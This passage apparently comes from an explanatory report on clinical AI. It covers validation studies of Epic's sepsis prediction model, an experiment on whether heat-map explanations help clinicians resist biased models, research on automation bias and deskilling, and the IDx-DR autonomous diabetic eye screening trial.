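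MedCity News (2021) noted that many hospitals had adopted sepsis software even though researchers had published little about its accuracy. Epic's own information sheet gave an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. Epic said customers could see the model's full formula and inputs, but a formula does not show how well a model will work on a particular hospital's patients. A later US rule required certified health-record software to make available 31 facts about each predictive tool.

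### The Michigan validation

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's records and published the results in June 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Using criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), they identified sepsis in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

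The area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Some news reports said the model classified 63% of patients correctly, which is a different measure.

Singh attributed much of the gap between this result and Epic's to how Epic had labelled sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted stays that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Like the cost label in the care-management score, this label depended on the care patients received. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and less useful to hospitals and patients.

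Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) combined three studies with 922,754 patients or stays and found an average area under the curve of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

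### How many patients staff must check to find one case

At a threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all stays, according to a summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood research institute. These figures are enough to work out the other measures:

1. The model flagged 2,552 − 1,709 = 843 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%.
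2. It flagged about 0.18 × 38,455 = 6,922 stays in total, so about 6,079 were false alarms.
3. The other 35,903 stays did not involve sepsis, so the false positive rate was 6,079/35,903 = 17% and the specificity was 83%.

The positive predictive value (PPV) follows from the prevalence p, the sensitivity and the specificity:

PPV = (p × sensitivity) / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

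With p = 0.066, this gives (0.066 × 0.33) / (0.066 × 0.33 + 0.934 × 0.17) = 0.12, or 12%. Staff would have to check about eight flagged patients (1/0.12) to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. The table shows the same rates for 1,000 stays.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

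The 44 missed patients are a safety problem if staff take the lack of an alert as reassurance. The 159 false alarms take time that nurses could spend on other patients, and some may lead to unnecessary tests or antibiotics.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after seeing too many that are wrong or unhelpful. At a PPV of 12%, a nurse who dismissed every alert would be right 88% of the time, so she would learn to ignore them. She would also dismiss the correct ones, and the system's sensitivity in practice would fall below 33%.

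A hospital can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for several hours after the first one. This saves time but does not make the first alert any more likely to be correct.

### Alerts that come after the doctor has acted

An alert is most useful if it arrives before anyone suspects sepsis. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

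Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this affected the model's apparent accuracy. They used 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 3,766 of which involved sepsis, and calculated the results with three cut-off times.

| Scores included | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
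| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The team counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate (a blood test used for suspected sepsis) as signs of treatment. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Before any such order, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Some of the decline may reflect how little the record contains early in a stay, but an early alert to a nurse would be based on the same limited record.

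*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers two emergency departments in Houston. The model's sensitivity was 14.7%, its positive predictive value was 7.6%, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### The surge in alerts at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted alerts across four health systems in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). They compared one week of alerts from three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with one week from three weeks after it.

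| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this does not explain the whole increase. Even if every patient who would have triggered an alert had stayed and only the others had left, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be 14%. An extra 410 alerts a day raised the figure to 21%.

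The researchers did not check whether the alerts were correct. Many of them may have been, because COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But hospitals had designed their responses mainly for bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong treatment.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 validation. It told Jercich that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses on ordinary wards would need a higher one. Epic also said the study had ignored the local tuning required before use, and that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

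The choice of threshold cannot explain the low area under the curve, which takes every possible threshold into account. It does affect the PPV. Aquino, writing in *CAP Today*, describes an Epic report in which the PPV was 16% at a threshold of 4% and 50% at a threshold of 40%. But the threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan's operations committee had chosen it for the hospital's alerts. A higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases missed at 6.

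The point about tuning is stronger, though some hospitals told STAT that refining the model took at least a year. The alert might also have helped the 183 patients get antibiotics sooner. They make up about 7% of the stays with sepsis. The alert flagged 6,922 stays in total, so staff would have had to check about 38 patients for each of the 183.

### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan results came out, and released it in 2022. The new model combines many decision trees and can be trained on each hospital's own records. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that Epic also changed the label to Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure.

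In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 patient encounters, including emergency visits, at four health systems. For each system, they found the threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
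| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis rate among patients tested | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

The new model did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version had an area under the curve of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. The timing problem also shrank. The new model still scored 0.80 to 0.90 when the team counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate.

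Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if a basic blood count is not yet available, so these figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in that period. In Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases counted as missed, the sensitivity there would be 42% (0.6 × 0.7). The Sepsis-3 label also counts only patients who had cultures and antibiotics, so the results don't show whether the model detects untreated sepsis.

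The PPV also depends on which alerts count as correct. If an alert on Monday counts as correct when the patient develops sepsis on Thursday, staff at the four systems would need to check four to eight alerts to find one case of sepsis. If sepsis has to begin within 12 hours of the alert, they would need to check 21 to 35. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reported a PPV of 14.5% per hospital stay but about 4% per prediction, which is roughly 24 false alerts for every true one.

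In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the original model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

### Whether sepsis alerts save lives

An accurate alert helps patients only if staff respond and treat them sooner. Epic has said that deaths from sepsis fell by 22% at Prisma Health and 7% at Yale after each introduced its model. If these figures compare death rates before and after the change, other improvements in care may explain part of the fall. The 2026 study of the new version was not designed to measure deaths.

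A rival tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), is supported by stronger evidence, though not from a randomised trial. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it, and Bayesian Health sells it. A study published in 2022 followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals as staff used the system. HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients* (2022) reports that patients were less likely to die in hospital if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. CIDRAP puts the reduction at 18%. However, the wards that responded quickly may have had more staff or easier cases. The comparison also measures the benefit of responding quickly to an alert, not the benefit of having the software.

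The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the Bayesian Health product on 30 April 2026 as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). That finding does not establish that the product saves lives. In a validation at four hospitals, the tool had a sensitivity of 79.4% and a specificity of 89.5%, according to the FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics (2026). Only 11.7% of its flags were correct, in a population where about 3% had sepsis.

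That is about the same as the 12% that researchers criticised in Epic's first model, but sepsis was more than twice as common in the Michigan study. At Michigan's prevalence of 6.6%, the rival's sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 35% per stay. A low PPV may be acceptable if the tool catches most cases early and staff can check each alert quickly.

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies and found that patients' risk of death was 19% lower with sepsis alerts. This is an average over different systems, so a hospital cannot assume that its own product has the same effect.

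### Testing the model on local patients

The four-system study shows why a hospital should not copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own threshold of 14, it would have missed more than 40% of the cases tested. Yet health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them internally, according to Wong and colleagues, who cite a 2025 survey of US hospitals.

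Even a large hospital may struggle to test for bias on its own. Wong and colleagues found no sign that the new model worked disproportionately badly for any group by age, sex, race or ethnicity. But they compared areas under the curve, which do not measure how many cases a given threshold misses in each group. MetroHealth had only 30 Asian patients with sepsis in about a year. If the model caught 60% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/30) ≈ 0.18). Hospitals would have to pool results to detect anything smaller than a very large gap between groups.

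### Running a silent trial

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe a silent trial at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area:

1. The hospitals matched the inputs of Epic's new model to their own records and trained it on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023.
2. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes and stored the scores out of sight.
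3. The researchers checked a random sample of 35 records to confirm that their software identified sepsis correctly.
4. They compared the scores with what happened in 198,494 encounters, using three definitions of sepsis.

The area under the curve was 0.89 for the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 for Medicare's and 0.85 for the CDC's. At a threshold of 9 under the Sepsis-3 definition, the model detected 82% of cases, a median of 3.4 hours in advance, and staff would have had to check 8.7 patients for each case found.

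The trial also showed how the choice of patients can make a model look more accurate. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A hospital planning to use alerts only on its wards would need to look at the lower figure.

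A hospital should run the silent trial before alerts go live, because alerts can change the data. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the Sepsis-3 definition, which makes the alert look correct. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs about 369 sepsis cases (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05²). If 3% of its patients have sepsis, that requires about 12,300 encounters, which a hospital with 30,000 encounters a year would collect in about five months. A small pilot should follow, because a silent trial cannot show how nurses will respond to alerts.

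### Naming an owner and a rule for switching off

Someone at the hospital needs the authority to choose the threshold, review the results and stop the alerts. Agyei uses the Epic Sepsis Model as one of four cases of unclear responsibility for clinical AI. The developer can say hospitals should have tuned the model, and hospitals can say they relied on the developer's figures. Naming a responsible person before launch gives nurses someone to tell when alerts go wrong, though it does not settle who is legally liable. Runquist also wants leaders to put governance in place before deployment, and proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those serving many low-income patients.

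Wong, Cao and colleagues conclude from the pandemic surge that health systems must be able to assess and disable alerts quickly. A hospital could, for example, require a review whenever the share of patients with alerts stays 50% above normal for a week. In the 24 hospitals, the normal share was about 9%, so the limit would have been 13.5%. The average share passed that limit in the third week after the first COVID-19 case, reaching 15%. Michigan paused its alerts one to two weeks later. Counting alerts doesn't measure whether they are correct, so the owner would also need to check regularly for drift in the model's accuracy.

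The rule should also specify how staff will look for sepsis while the alerts are off. The four health systems in the 2026 study depended on the alerts for patient care, so they could not run both versions silently. A hospital that depends on its alerts in this way needs a manual screening routine that nurses still know how to use.

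## An experiment on whether explanations help doctors resist a biased model

In hospitals, the output of a health AI system often goes through human review, in which a doctor or nurse examines it before deciding whether to act on it. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration calls for developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable to clinicians, and regulators hope that explanations will help reviewers notice mistakes. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised test of this idea in the medical journal *JAMA*.

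### Interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

A model is interpretable by construction if people can follow its whole calculation. For example, an asthma score might give a child two points for an emergency visit in the past year and one for living with a smoker, with a nurse calling if the total reaches three. These points explain the result exactly because they are the whole calculation. Ning, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Advancing ethical AI in healthcare through interpretability*, list scoring systems, decision trees and logistic regression as such models, but accept that images and free text may need more complex ones.

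Developers can add an explanation to a complex model afterwards, called a post hoc explanation. SHAP, a common method, divides a prediction among the inputs. If the average child's risk is 10% and one child's is 35%, SHAP might attribute 15 points of the difference to past emergency visits, 12 to recent steroid prescriptions and −2 to age. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends such methods but acknowledges that they can be inaccurate and that two methods may explain the same prediction differently.

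Simple models are sometimes less accurate, but not always. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate machine learning methods and was as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score.

### How software produces a heat map

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. One widely used method, Grad-CAM, works as follows:

1. The software runs an X-ray through the model. The model's later layers contain grids called feature maps, each of which records how strongly one visual pattern appears in each part of the image.
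2. The user picks an output to explain, such as the score for pneumonia.
3. The software calculates how much that score would change if the value in each cell of each feature map rose slightly.
4. It averages these changes over each feature map, which gives the map a weight, w.
5. For each cell, it multiplies the value in every feature map, A, by that map's weight and adds the results. It sets negative totals to zero, so the heat in a cell is max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …).
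6. It stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours the cells with the highest values.

Suppose a model has two feature maps, one that responds to cloudy lungs and one that responds to faint bones.

| Part of the X-ray | Cloudy lung (weight 0.2) | Faint bone (weight 0.9) | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower lung | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Spine | 0 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The heat map would be brightest over the spine, which would suggest that the pneumonia score depends on something other than the lungs. But real feature maps are not labeled, so a doctor can see which area raised the score but not why that area raised it.

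### The experiment and its results

The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, they completed an online survey between April 2022 and January 2023. Each read nine short case descriptions, or vignettes, about patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden failure of the lungs to supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. The vignettes included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray.

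Participants judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They saw two cases without AI, six with a model's ratings for the three diseases, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone.

Some of the ratings came from models the team had deliberately trained to be biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one that rated pneumonia as highly likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The heat maps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these explanations obvious and expected participants to notice the problem.

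Without AI, participants were right in 73% of their assessments. The table shows their approximate accuracy with each kind of model and the percentage-point change from 73%.

| Model | Ratings alone | Ratings and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76% (+2.9) | 77% (+4.4) |
| Biased | 62% (−11.3) | 64% (−9.1) |

The heat maps therefore recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and the researchers concluded that the maps did not significantly reduce the harm. Most of the loss was in specificity, because participants diagnosed diseases the patients did not have.

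Based on these figures, a model with heat maps would lower average accuracy if it were biased for more than about a third of patients (4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1) = 33%). Below that share, average accuracy would rise, but it would still fall for the affected group, such as people over 80.

### What the vignettes cannot show

The participants were younger than average and had no real patient to examine. They also saw each kind of model only a few times. The effect in practice could be larger or smaller, because clinicians on a ward might learn over several months that the pneumonia ratings were unreliable for older patients, or they might be too busy to look at the heat maps. The Hospitalist adds that other clinicians might have understood the explanations better than these participants, whose job is to make treatment decisions.

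The biased models were also cruder than most real ones. This makes the result more worrying, because a model that is slightly worse for one group would be harder to notice. But the experiment cannot show how often hospitals use biased models or how many patients those models harm.

Some researchers have made the setting more realistic. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors examined a mannequin and prescribed treatment for simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis, while a researcher played the nurse.

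### The case for relying on validation

Two years before the experiment, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that explanations cannot justify decisions about individual patients. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular case, so they rely on intuition. If a heat map highlights a cloudy area of lung, a doctor may assume that the model responded to the cloudiness, when it may have responded to something else in the same place. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore want developers to test models thoroughly on internal and external data, and they advise against requiring explainability for clinical use.

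Jabbour's results support this position. Suppose 40 of 100 patients over 80 have pneumonia and a model flags all 100. Its sensitivity in that group is 100%, but its specificity is zero. Validating the model by age group would reveal this before any doctor used it. Heat maps may also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but that further increase was not statistically significant.

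### What explanations can still do

Explanations can help developers find faults. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that used a priest's visit as a strong sign that a patient would soon die. The prediction may be accurate, but it could fail in a hospital where priests visit more patients or none. A developer who sees from an explanation that the model relies on these visits can remove the input before testing the model on patients. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour, so the main disagreement is about using them for individual patients.

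Even there, the type of data matters. Cinà and colleagues point out that doctors can interpret a glucose level or body-mass index, but not a single pixel. If the explanation for a high risk score highlights a glucose reading that the doctor knows is wrong, she has good reason to distrust the score.

Cinà and colleagues also argue that developers can use both validation and explanation rather than choosing between them. Validating the pneumonia model by age would expose its bias, but only if someone thought to compare age groups. A heat map that highlighted bones could prompt a developer to make that comparison.

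Patients have a separate claim to an explanation, which EU law partly recognises. A patient who learns that her asthma score was low because she had no emergency visits can reply that she went to a hospital in another city. *The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* argues that an explanation could list the main factors or those that decisively affected the result, and that people do not need an account of the entire process.

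But patients deserve accurate reasons. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises an article in *Science* in which Babic and colleagues warn that post hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better. If nobody can reliably explain an output, it may be more honest to tell the patient how often the system is right for similar people and what other evidence the doctor considered.

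### Written explanations from language models

Large language models can explain a diagnosis in sentences, which may be easier to check than a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats.

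| Format of advice | Radiologists' gain over no AI | GPT-4's own accuracy | Wrong advice followed when the explanation was also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 2.5 points (not significant) | 65% (first choice) | 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

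The evidence is mixed for Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch errors. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with little or no explanation, and GPT-4 made only four mistakes in the step-by-step format. That format still did better after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct, but it had no significant benefit in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. The clearest finding is that listing five diagnoses can make a wrong first choice more persuasive.

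### Automation bias in experienced and trained clinicians

Experience gives only partial protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than with real products, so these figures do not show how large the effect is in ordinary screening.

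*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller study of brain scans. False AI findings reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal from 63% to 23%, but very experienced readers did not change their ratings.

Clinicians may also miss more when the software flags nothing. Sánchez describes a study of ten NHS breast-screening readers. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

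Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. All could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's advice, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The doctors who received those errors had an average diagnostic score of 73%, compared with 85% for the others. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

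### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on AI may also become less able to work without it. Sánchez found direct evidence of this in one study, by Budzyń and colleagues, of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without AI in the three months after. The patients or other conditions may have changed between the two periods.

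A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
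| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group's rates before and after AI did not differ significantly after adjusting for differences between individual endoscopists. The experienced group is the better comparison with the Polish study, and its margin of error still allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%. The two studies also counted different things, and the Polish centres were still using AI for other patients. It is therefore uncertain whether AI weakens endoscopists' skills.

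### Making human review more effective

Having clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's can reduce automation bias. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that doctors deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation first, especially if it came with an explanation. Patients may prefer this order too. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to AI-assisted diagnosis disappeared when the doctor made an independent assessment first.

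However, seeing the AI's opinion first can improve results when the AI is usually right. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 doctors. In both, the software listed where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed, and commented on each diagnosis. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% when they used conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% higher on final diagnoses and next steps. No errors were planted in the AI's advice, so the trial does not show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

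It did reveal a problem with using AI for a second opinion. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when the doctor went first, but in only 3% when the AI went first. The doctor's answer had apparently influenced the AI. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case without that answer and withholding the result until the doctor has recorded a diagnosis.

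Hospitals can also focus human attention where it is most useful. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported breast screening assigned roughly 90% of examinations to one radiologist each instead of the usual two. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI. The trial measured the radiologists and the software together, which tests human review better than measuring the software's accuracy alone.

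Sánchez suggests monitoring how often clinicians override a deployed system and regularly testing how well they perform without it, though nobody has yet shown that these measures improve safety. Override rates can at least reveal when clinicians are failing to catch errors. If a system is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases and clinicians override it in 10, they have missed at least half of its errors. A hospital would need to check a sample of cases against the patients' later outcomes, both to estimate the error rate and to see whether the overrides were correct.

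## AI that screens for diabetic eye disease

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, analyses photographs of the retina and tells a clinic whether a patient with diabetes should see an eye specialist, without a doctor looking at the photographs first. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. Google developed a system for the same disease and tried it in Thai clinics from 2018, where poor photographs and slow internet connections caused problems that laboratory tests had not revealed.

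### The disease and the screening gap

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, which may leak or become blocked. Patients can also develop macular oedema, a build-up of fluid in the macula, the centre of the retina. More than 24,000 people in the United States lose some or all of their sight to diabetic retinopathy each year, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Treatment works best early, before patients notice symptoms. US guidelines therefore recommend regular eye examinations, but fewer than half of patients keep to the schedule.

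In the United States, obstacles to screening include transport, lack of free time and the inconvenience of a separate appointment. Thailand also has too few specialists. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports 1,500 ophthalmologists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, and half of those doctors practise in Bangkok. Both developers therefore wanted to test patients at clinics the patients already visited.

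### How IDx-DR examines an eye

1. A member of the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye.
2. An algorithm checks the photographs and asks for new ones if they are blurred, dark or badly aimed.
3. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times.
4. Separate detectors search for the recognised signs of the disease, such as haemorrhages, fatty deposits and microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels).
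5. Another algorithm combines the detectors' findings and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease.

Abràmoff and colleagues present the fourth step as a protection against bias. Doctors diagnose retinopathy from the same signs in every racial group, so a system that looks only for those signs is less likely to use race as a shortcut, as chest X-ray models might. The design also makes the system's results easier to explain, because an eye doctor can see a haemorrhage in a photograph. But the system may still detect these signs better in some people than in others. In the trial, people under 65 had more false alarms, probably because younger retinas often have a sheen that resembles fatty deposits.

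### The reference standard

The developers chose a harder test than comparing the system with doctors who looked at the same photographs. Expert photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures of each participant's eyes, along with scans that measured the thickness of the retina. Three specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin then graded the pictures on an established severity scale. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024) call this a prognostic standard, meaning one tied to what later happens to patients. That link comes from earlier research on the scale, as the trial did not follow participants to see who lost their sight.

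The system had a sensitivity of 87% in the trial, compared with 97% for a nearly identical version in a laboratory study. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the trial's stricter standard, photographs taken by beginners and a less selected group of patients.

### The pivotal trial

The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites in 2017. About 29% were African American and 16% Hispanic. Existing clinic staff who had never photographed eyes operated the cameras after four hours of training.

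| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 82.5% |
| Participants with a usable result | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% | None stated |

The system identified 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, and 37 of the 38 whose disease threatened their vision. The confidence interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% target, but the trial's statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly identified 33% to 73% of cases, as defined by the same severity scale.

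The researchers recruited extra participants with high blood sugar to find enough cases. Among the 500 analysed participants recruited normally, 97 (19.4%) had the disease. In 1,000 such patients, the system would correctly flag about 169, wrongly flag 75 and miss 25. Its positive predictive value would be 69%, far higher than that of most sepsis alerts. A false alarm leads to an eye examination rather than treatment.

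### Participants without a result

The trial's accuracy figures leave out 73 of the 892 people who completed its procedures. Forty lacked a complete grade from the reading centre, and the system could not read the photographs of the other 33. If the system had been wrong about all of those 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

In the study by Abràmoff and colleagues, 34 of 265 Black participants (13%) were missing from the analysis, compared with 34 of 557 White participants (6%). The study reports no significant racial difference between the people who could be analysed and those who could not, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The published figures do not break down these missing participants by cause, so the photographs may not explain the gap. Cloudy lenses were also much more common among the missing participants.

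The trial found no significant difference in sensitivity by race, but it was too small to detect a moderate one. Black people made up 28% of the analysed sample. If they made up the same share of the 198 people with the disease, the margin of error for the system's sensitivity among them would be about 9 percentage points either way. Only 12 analysed participants were Asian.

The system screens for only one disease. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system flagged five of them. An eye doctor might have noticed the sign in the other six, so a clinic has to tell patients that a negative result does not replace a full eye examination.

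### Accountability and liability

IDx, which developed the system, paid for the trial, and its founder, Michael Abràmoff, led the published study. To limit the company's influence, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial and withheld the results and images from the company until the data were final.

The developer also accepts contractual liability for the system in place of the clinicians who use it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. Developer liability makes sense for an autonomous product, because a family doctor who cannot interpret a retinal photograph has no way to catch the system's mistakes. It also gives the developer a financial reason to avoid errors. But someone at the clinic still has to make sure a patient with a positive result gets an appointment.

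### Whether more patients get tested

Johns Hopkins Medicine, a health system based in Baltimore, began installing the AI system in some of its primary care clinics in 2020. Huang and colleagues compared the share of patients who had a yearly eye test before and after the change, counting tests from either the AI system or an eye doctor. The study covered more than 17,000 patients in each year.

| Patients | AI clinics, 2019 | AI clinics, 2021 | Other clinics, 2019 | Other clinics, 2021 |
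|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46.1% | 54.5% | 40.4% | 40.3% |
| Black | 45.5% | 57.4% | 40.9% | 39.7% |
| White | 45.7% | 51.0% | 40.5% | 40.4% |
| Asian | 61.1% | 60.9% | 43.4% | 41.3% |
| Medicaid | 30.2% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 31.6% |
| Preferred language not English | 45.5% | 47.7% | 37.1% | 37.5% |

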